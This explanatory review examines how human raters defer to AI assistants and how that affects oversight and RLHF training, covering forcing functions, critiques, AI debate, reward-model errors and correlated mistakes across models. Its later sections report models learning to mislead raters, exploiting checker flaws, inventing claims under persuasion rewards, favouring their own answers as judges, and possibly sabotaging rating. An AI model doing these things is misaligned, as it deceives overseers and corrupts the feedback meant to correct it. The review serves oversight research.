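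Ease of checking explains more of the contrast between Worledge and colleagues' law students and Jain and colleagues' crowd workers. Both groups saw a verdict and supporting quotations, and they may have caught similar shares of the wrong verdicts. But the crowd workers rejected about 14% of correct verdicts, roughly three to five times the law students' estimated rate. A reliable citation may help reviewers confirm correct answers as much as it helps them catch wrong ones. The crowd workers' task was probably also harder, because they judged sentences chosen because the assistant's confidence in them was low. Hiding the verdict helped the crowd workers, but Worledge and colleagues did not test whether hiding the recommendation would help the law students.

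Planted errors may have had so little effect on the scores in *EduPanel* because its raters had already committed to a score before seeing the AI's output. The law students saw the recommendation first and still caught most of its mistakes, which suggests that showing the recommendation first does less harm when people can easily check it. None of these studies varied the order of judging while keeping everything else the same.

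Judging first also gives a developer ratings that the AI has not influenced. The developer can combine these statistically with the AI's verdicts, so raters don't have to recognise the assistant's mistakes or decide how much to trust it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgments in this way improves accuracy, and Berger and colleagues describe the benefit as well documented.

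## Do critiques, debates and forced first answers make raters judge for themselves?

Asking raters to answer before they see the AI's verdict may also improve their final ratings, because they then have their own answer to compare with the verdict. Designers of rating tools have also tried to reduce deference with delays, explanations, critiques and debates. Any of these can make raters accept fewer wrong verdicts, but so can anything that makes them distrust the assistant. It therefore matters just as much whether a remedy makes raters reject more correct verdicts.

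### Forcing people to think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick acceptance of advice so that people think before they act on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

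In one version, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these versions with no AI and with ordinary interfaces that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

| Share who found the right ingredient | AI wrong | AI right | All items |
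|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Forcing functions | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

(The middle column follows from the other two, because the AI was right on three quarters of the items.)

With forcing, people copied 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 64%. When the AI was wrong, people with an ordinary interface did 41 points worse than people without AI, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. When the AI was right, forcing lowered performance by about 5 points. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

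If people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, the forcing functions would lower overall accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 80% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. These estimates are rough because they depend on a small difference between rounded averages. The three forcing functions did not differ measurably, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

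Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored above the median, forcing reduced copying of wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, copying fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. They concluded that forcing mostly helps people who like to think, and might widen the gap between them and others. But when the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient more often. The rate rose from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The benefit was more unequal for the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement.

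Participants found the forcing versions more complex than the ordinary ones. People who enjoy thinking trusted the forcing versions less and were less willing to use them often, though they benefited at least as much as other participants. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A developer that chooses rating tools by raters' preferences may therefore choose the ones that encourage deference.

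### A first answer does not protect the final one

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, examined how seeing a wrong AI verdict affects people's first answers. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate the probability that each of three defendants was guilty as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI agreed with the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants gave their judgment before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other half gave it afterwards.

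In the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing its assessment were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. The people who judged first then saw the assessment, and both groups could confirm or change their answers. After this step, the share who were correct fell to 43.2% among those who had judged first, compared with 34.2% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

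Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong assessment, while 32 chose "medium", which was also wrong. Most of the errors therefore came from compromise, which makes sense for a numerical estimate but here turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

People who judged first also had to do without the AI's good advice. Among people who saw the AI's assessment before judging, 63.2% got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it. A developer that asks for a first answer should therefore store it separately, because a tool that keeps only the final answer loses most of the independent judgment from the first step.

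*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods did particularly poorly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Another approach is to show the AI's work first and then ask people to question it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed plans and drafts written by GPT-4o for five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third did both.

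None of these prompts significantly reduced acceptance of the flawed work compared with no prompt. In the raw figures, people asked to identify assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, that group's feedback was the least accurate, so the experiment is not reliable evidence that this prompt helps. Participants rated the double prompt the most helpful, although it made no measurable difference to how many errors they accepted.

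### Making answers cheaper to check

Forcing makes people spend more effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest reducing the effort that checking takes. They treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the cost of checking an answer against the benefit. A simple version of the idea is that checking is worthwhile when

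(1 − *p*) × *c* × *b* > *e*,

where *p* is how often the assistant is right, *c* is the chance that a check corrects an error, *b* is the reward for a right answer and *e* is the cost of the effort. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, a right answer earns 50 cents and a check always works, then checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, it is worth only 2.5 cents. A rational rater will therefore check a better assistant less often, even if its errors are just as easy to spot.

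Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. As an explanation, some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

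- **Harder mazes:** without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. The highlighted route reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions on the largest mazes, but made no clear difference on small or medium ones.
- **Harder explanations:** when the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted route, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation.
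- **Higher pay:** people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

On the largest mazes, the highlighted route also raised overall accuracy, so people did not resist bad advice merely by rejecting more advice of every kind. Forcing did not raise overall accuracy in the meal experiment. The maze accuracy result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it fits the theory, because an easy check can confirm a right answer as well as expose a wrong one. The law students in Worledge and colleagues' study had a similar advantage when they could click a citation to see the relevant passage.

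The theory may also explain why explanations often failed in earlier experiments, where checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. To check an AI's explanation of its answer about a text, for instance, a person had to read the text anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that when people and the AI were about equally accurate, explanations seemed to make people accept more of both its right and its wrong answers. On the items the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have without the AI.

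Showing only part of the AI's reasoning, so that people have to work out the rest, does not seem to be the best approach either. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. A complete solution takes longer to read, but the reader doesn't have to reconstruct missing steps before looking for a mistake.

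The maze experiments were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible error. A language model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and reading it may not reveal the error. In the formula, the effort *e* and the chance *c* that the check corrects the error are then both small. Ibrahim and colleagues cite recent studies finding that people are often unaware that a language model's explanations can be inconsistent or may not reflect how it reached its answer. Raters who don't know this will overestimate how much they learn from an explanation. A quotation from a source is safer in this respect, because a rater can compare it with the original.

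People also decide whether to check an answer based on how much effort they expect checking to take and what they expect it to achieve. Shaw and Nave's results on easily checked puzzles suggest that people can be wrong about both. Someone who feels sure that an answer is right sees no benefit in checking it, even if that would take very little effort.

### Critiques

An AI critique lists possible faults in an output. It should make checking easier, since a rater can examine a few specific passages instead of the whole text. It also gives the rater a reason to doubt an answer that would otherwise look finished. Microsoft (2024), a review of about 50 papers, names AI self-critiques, first-person expressions of uncertainty, and explanations that focus on verification as methods that help reduce over-reliance.

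However, raters who catch more errors are not necessarily evaluating the answers, because they can defer to a critique just as they can to a verdict. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 15 of them wrong, and a critic objects to 12 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones.

| What the rater does | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 0 | 85 |
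| Agrees with every objection | 12 | 16 | 81 |
| Checks each objection and judges three quarters of them correctly | 9 | 4 | 90 |

The rater who agrees with every objection has the lowest overall accuracy but catches the most errors, so a study that reported only errors caught would rank this rater first. To find out whether people are judging the critiques, researchers also need to count the false alarms that raters accept and compare the raters with the critic working alone.

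One of the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to testing a perfect critic. For 15 participants, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them ever accepted a wrong exit. This shows that people will reject an answer when its error is obvious. But the blue appeared only on wrong routes, so participants could have learned to reject anything blue without looking for the wall. Sometimes marking correct routes blue as well would have shown whether they were checking for the wall.

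Critiques can also mislead by omission. A rater who examines only the passages a critic mentions will miss any error the critic missed. The readers in the breast-screening pilot may have made this mistake, since they caught far fewer cancers when the tool had not marked them. The risk is greater when a model criticises its own work.

### How debate is supposed to work

Critiques still leave the rater with one answer to accept or reject. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person, called the judge, picks one. The judge can't simply copy the AI's verdict, because the two systems disagree. Each system also has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Debate depends on the hope that a lie is harder to defend convincingly than to refute.

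Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and takes questions. They assign the answer at random, so the adviser is wrong about half the time, and a judge who always followed the adviser would score about 50%.

This explains why a more persuasive single adviser can make judges worse. If a judge would be right on a share *u* of the questions alone, and the adviser wins the judge over on a share *d*, whether or not the adviser is right, then

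accuracy = *u* + *d* × (½ − *u*).

A judge who scores 61% alone will score 55.5% if the adviser is persuasive half the time, and 50% if the adviser always is. Any judge who does better than chance alone gets closer to chance as the adviser becomes more persuasive. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so judges can benefit if the truth is easier to argue for.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early evidence. When debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, debate worked better than a single adviser (Michael and colleagues, 2023), and making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy (Khan and colleagues, 2024). When the debaters had no hidden text, judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered without any arguments.

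### What debate protects people from

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on subjects people already had strong opinions about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about it were true. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, played either the debaters or a single adviser. Each session lasted about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in which judges could ask questions.

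The researchers reported the single adviser's results separately for people it agreed with and people it disagreed with. Combining the two groups gives the effects of right and wrong advice.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

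Judges showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They switched from a wrong first answer 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, and from a right first answer 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. The adviser still wasn't useful overall, because it was wrong in slightly more than half of the sessions.

Debate mainly helped people keep their right answers. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned 36% of their right answers with the single adviser and 13% with debate. They corrected about the same share of their wrong answers with the two methods, 42% and 43%. Among sceptics, debate also did better than the single adviser, but the difference could be due to chance.

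Judges were 33 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after wrong advice from a single adviser, but 14 points less accurate than after right advice. The advantage of debate therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, the two methods would be equally accurate when the adviser was right about 70% of the time. If the adviser was right 85% of the time, judges would score about 77% with the adviser and 70% after a debate.

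A good assistant's verdict is useful information, and a debate hides it from the rater by giving both answers an equally capable advocate. That loss is worth accepting if the assistant may be trying to mislead the rater, or if nobody knows how often it is right. If the assistant is honest and accurate, the rater loses more good advice than bad.

### Debate with a newer model

Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. Each of the 507 participants judged a question about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. They chose between two statements, read a debate with three short arguments per side, and chose again.

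Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The rise with debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started below chance and would have improved to about 50% if its members had ignored the arguments and tossed a coin for their second answer. The debate percentages correspond to about 92 people, so the final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

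Other participants read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, and their results strengthen the evidence. Across both groups, 61.3% of judges were right after the debate. That is still low for a choice between two answers, and Carro and colleagues did not report how often people would have been right after seeing the model's own preferred answer. The experiment therefore shows that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but not that it works better than an ordinary assistant.

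Shorter exchanges of opposing arguments brought no measurable overall gain in experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues. Combining several judges' votes may help more than lengthening the exchange. When Carro and colleagues combined votes after the debate and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 45.8% before the debate. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, since people who talked in groups were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. A discussion can lead everyone to the same mistake, which a vote can't then correct.

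Judges' confidence after a debate also helped predict whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the pooled group. A developer could keep only these confident judgments, but would then pay for nearly four debates to get each usable one.

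## What does a model learn from ratings that repeat the assistant?

Developers seldom train a chatbot directly on people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps.

1. People rate a set of outputs.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. The chatbot writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

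People cannot rate every output during training, so a reward model trained on their ratings does it instead, but it also learns their mistakes. If every rater behaves like Ann, who copied all of the assistant's verdicts in the 100-item example, the human ratings the developer paid for are in effect AI ratings. The reward model then learns to predict the assistant's verdict, and the chatbot learns to write what the assistant approves.

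### Shared errors survive a vote

Developers often collect several ratings per item and use the majority rating. This works well when raters make different mistakes. If five raters are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time, because it fails only when at least three of them are wrong about the same item.

Five raters like Ann gain nothing from voting. Five raters like Ben, who accepted two thirds of the assistant's wrong verdicts, gain a little. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three of them accept a given wrong verdict is

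10 × (2/3)³ × (1/3)² + 5 × (2/3)⁴ × (1/3) + (2/3)⁵ = 0.79.

The vote is 88% accurate, compared with 85% for Ben alone, but the gain comes entirely from the items the assistant got right. Ben alone rejects 5 of the 85 right verdicts, and the vote rejects almost none. But the vote accepts about 12 wrong verdicts, up from 10 for Ben alone, because voting amplifies whatever most raters tend to do, and raters like Ben tend to accept. A panel of 25 would accept about 96% of the wrong verdicts, and its accuracy would fall to 85.6%.

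### Errors that a model can learn

Shared errors do more harm in training than in a vote, because the model's outputs change in response to the ratings. The best evidence comes from training with automatic checkers, such as programs that compare an answer with an answer key. Human raters may behave differently, but these experiments let researchers compare the reward with the truth at every step. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 such studies and concludes that an error's structure matters more than its frequency.

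Let *f* be the share of wrong outputs that a checker approves and *m* the share of right outputs that it rejects. If the errors are random, a right output earns, on average,

1 − *f* − *m*

more reward than a wrong one. With both shares at 15%, the difference is 0.70 instead of 1. Training still favours right outputs, so random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when the developer can afford only a fixed amount of training.

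A model can learn to trigger rating errors that depend on a feature of its output, but not random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small language models on decimal arithmetic and built known errors into the checker that graded their answers. When the checker erred at random, or always rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. When it approved every answer that contained a certain word, the outcome depended on the word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect checker and levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing code-like text with made-up results. Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, and that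 training could collapse even if wrong approvals were very rare at first.

An assistant's blind spot could work in the same way. If it tends to approve false claims that include a precise date, raters who copy it will tend to reward those claims too, and the chatbot will write more of them. If this continues until the assistant is wrong about half of the outputs, Ann's accuracy falls to 50%. Ben's falls to about 64% if he still accepts 94% of the assistant's right verdicts and rejects a third of its wrong ones.

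| | One rater, before | Five voting, before | One rater, after | Five voting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 85% | 97% | 85% | 97% |
| Like Ben | 85% | 88% | 64% | 60% |
| Like Ann | 85% | 85% | 50% | 50% |

After the shift, a vote among five raters like Ben is less accurate than one of them alone. A developer who tested the vote before training would have seen it improve accuracy, and would have no reason to expect this reversal.

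Recurring errors in ratings do not always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined models that learned to program with incomplete tests. In 12% to 14% of the cases where at least one attempt at a task passed, every program that passed was wrong. Training rewarded wrong code quite often, yet the experiment detected no increase in these false approvals. Gupta and Joshi argue that a model exploits an error only if it can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

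The risk seems greater when the errors come from the model itself. In experiments where a model supplied its own rewards, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that errors linked to the model's own behaviour did more damage than the same number of unrelated errors. Wrong approvals also did more damage than wrong rejections. If raters defer to an assistant that uses the same model that wrote the outputs, their errors are linked to that model's behaviour in a similar way.

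The effect of rating errors also depends on which items they fall on. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on human preferences between pairs of responses, after reversing some of the preferences. Reversing the clearest 30% of pairs changed 23% of one reward model's own preferences, whereas reversing the closest 30% changed 40%, nearly as many as reversing a random half of all pairs (44%). Novices are probably most likely to defer on close calls, so they may copy the assistant's errors on the pairs where errors do the most damage. A routine check could easily miss the problem, since reversing a random 10% of pairs lowered the reward model's measured accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

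### Approval without correctness

In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that training a model could make people approve its answers more often without improving them. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and used automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each output. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the story task, people approved 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. If the same happened to Ben, he would reject fewer than a third of the trained model's wrong verdicts, and his accuracy would fall below 64%.

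Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. When they repeated one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer model and other corrections, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Unlike in the original experiment, it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval can, in general, reward misleading answers.

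Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that they had left the information out deliberately, because human judges often can't read everything either. That is a weak defence of a claim about standard training, but it makes the experiment more relevant to novice raters. Like a rater who never opens the source, a reward model that isn't given the story can reward only how convincing an answer sounds. In the corrected version, the reward model was given the story to compare with the answer, and the trained model became more accurate.

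Later studies support the general concern by showing that models can learn the flaws in a measure of approval, but they did not test raters who copy an assistant. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but also made empty rhetoric and unverified claims more common. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. In one setting with stubborn listeners, a model went from about one invented claim per conversation to more than six. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) discusses evidence that models agree with users more after RLHF, possibly because raters prefer agreeable answers.

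### Different models, similar mistakes

A developer could choose an assistant from another company, hoping it makes different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and measured how much their mistakes overlapped beyond what chance would produce. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend on other data.

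After adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues also found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like the judges' own. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Meta model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model scored 51%.

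In a further experiment, they trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes, which suggests that a model learns less from a supervisor that shares its gaps in knowledge. This is a correlation, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of voting.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, their votes contain about as much information as

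*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *φ*)

independent votes. Nine AI judges from seven companies had an average correlation of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on this and two similar tests, although the answer key was itself a majority vote of human labels, which may flatter them. These people worked without an assistant. Showing everyone the same AI verdict could remove much of this advantage, because their errors would then become correlated too.

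How often all models fail on the same problem varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models tested failed on 5.2% of problems in one mathematics set, but that at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 graduate-level science questions. A developer with only two or three assistants is more likely to find that all of them fail on the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models on 46 science questions and found that all four were wrong on six. The models were often confident in their shared errors, so an answer can be wrong even when every model agrees on it with confidence.

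### A judge that favours its own answers

An assistant can also pass on a preference for its own work. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared answers to real clinical questions without knowing which of four AI systems had written them. The systems were OpenEvidence, which is built for doctors, and the general models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The three general models then judged the same pairs, also without the systems' names.

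The physicians preferred OpenEvidence and ranked GPT-5.5 last for accuracy. The AI judges generally ranked the same system first as the physicians did but differed on the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians', compared with 0.27 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. Combining several AI judges still gave a correlation of only −0.07.

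These correlations are rough because each ranking had only four places. OpenEvidence ranked first, but it also sent out the surveys, which is a reason for caution. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter than its rival's in 83% of comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, so length may explain part of the disagreement.

If a novice compares two medical answers with GPT-5.5's help and copies its choice, the developer receives a human rating that favours GPT-5.5's way of answering. Training on such ratings would make GPT-5.5's successor answer more like GPT-5.5. The physicians worked without an assistant, so the study can't show how much of this bias would remain in the ratings of a novice who tries to evaluate the advice.

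### Should people keep rating?

If raters only repeat the assistant, a developer could drop them and train on the AI's verdicts, which would be cheaper and wouldn't be mistaken for human judgment. Agarwal and colleagues' estimate that people add only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy alongside a newer model also supports dropping them. But average accuracy is a poor guide to training, where a rare error can become common once a model learns to trigger it. A developer with only AI raters would also have trouble noticing, because other AI raters may approve the same errors. This is a good reason to keep human raters, but only if they judge independently.

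Another option is to keep people only where their ratings add information that the AI lacks. Confidence routing is meant to do this, but it misses the errors that an AI makes confidently, which were about half of all errors in Jain and colleagues' system. People who judge only occasional cases may also lose the skill to judge them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the attention and expertise that oversight requires. If developers train on the resulting decisions, poor oversight can shape the next model. This last step is a warning about what could happen, and the studies they review concern parts of the process, such as loss of skill, more than the whole.

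Jain and colleagues expect that people will still be needed even if AI raters become more accurate, for three reasons.

- **Different weaknesses:** people and AI fail in different ways, so a model may find it harder to exploit both together than either alone.
- **Values:** people are the authority on what people want, and what they want changes over time.
- **Trust:** an advanced AI might sabotage the rating process. People can be dishonest too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people.

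All three reasons depend on people forming their own judgments. A rater who copies the assistant shares its weaknesses, reports its values instead of their own, and passes on any sabotage.

Even people who work alone may not report stable values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters invent an opinion when asked for one. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain why. On some trials, Wu secretly swapped the responses, so the explanation page presented the rejected one as the participant's choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the response they had rejected.

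These findings weaken the claim that every human rating records a human value. They don't favour AI raters, though, because AI raters have to learn about people's preferences from somewhere. The findings suggest asking fewer questions more carefully, for example by repeating some to see whether the answers stay the same.

### How to check for deference

An overseer can measure deference as researchers do, by having people rate a random sample of outputs with and without the assistant and comparing both sets of ratings with experts' answers. The sample must include outputs on which the assistant is confident, or the overseer will miss its confident errors.

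The sample also has to be large. With 300 outputs and an assistant that is right 85% of the time, about 45 of the assistant's verdicts will be wrong. If a rater like Ben judges all 300 and rejects a third of the wrong verdicts, the margin of error on that rejection rate is about 14 percentage points either way. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, only about 15 verdicts will be wrong, and the margin grows to 24 points.

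Planting errors in the assistant's verdicts, as *EduPanel* did, supplies more cases at less cost. The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, since a rater may reject an absurd verdict and still accept a plausible one. The developer has to remove the affected ratings before training. Asking raters to explain their choices can't replace planted errors. In Wu's experiment, people who missed a swap wrote explanations as long as their genuine ones and spent about the same time on them.

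A second assistant can reveal errors when it disagrees with the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much it will miss. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then both accept

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

of the false claims. In their data, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model accepts 15% of false claims, both will accept 6.8% in the first case and 5.6% in the second. With independent errors, the figure would be 2.3%. A second assistant therefore helps, but a different developer's name on it adds little. In the actual comparisons, which used two ways of reading a verdict from a model's internal activity, choosing different families slightly reduced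 shared errors with one method and slightly increased them with the other.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The overseer presents two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they share at least 6 errors. The true number may be much higher, because the check doesn't detect errors when models accept the false claim and reject the true one. An overseer could also give such pairs to assisted raters, showing each claim on a different day so that the raters don't notice the contradiction.

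Finally, the developer can report override accuracy, the share of overrides that were right. This figure depends on the assistant as well as the rater. If Ben always rejects a third of wrong verdicts and 6% of right ones, his override accuracy still changes with how often the assistant is wrong.

| Assistant's accuracy | Ben's overrides per 100 items | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|
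| 95% | 7 | 23% |
| 85% | 10 | 50% |
| 50% | 20 | 85% |

The report should also give the share of the assistant's errors that raters caught and the number of items behind each figure, because a developer who looked only at the last column might conclude that Ben was a poor judge with the best assistant and an excellent one with the worst. Developers can track the middle column throughout training because it doesn't require an answer key. If raters like Ben begin to override the same assistant twice as often, the model may have started to produce more of the errors that the assistant misses. Raters like Ann would not reveal this change, because they never override the assistant.
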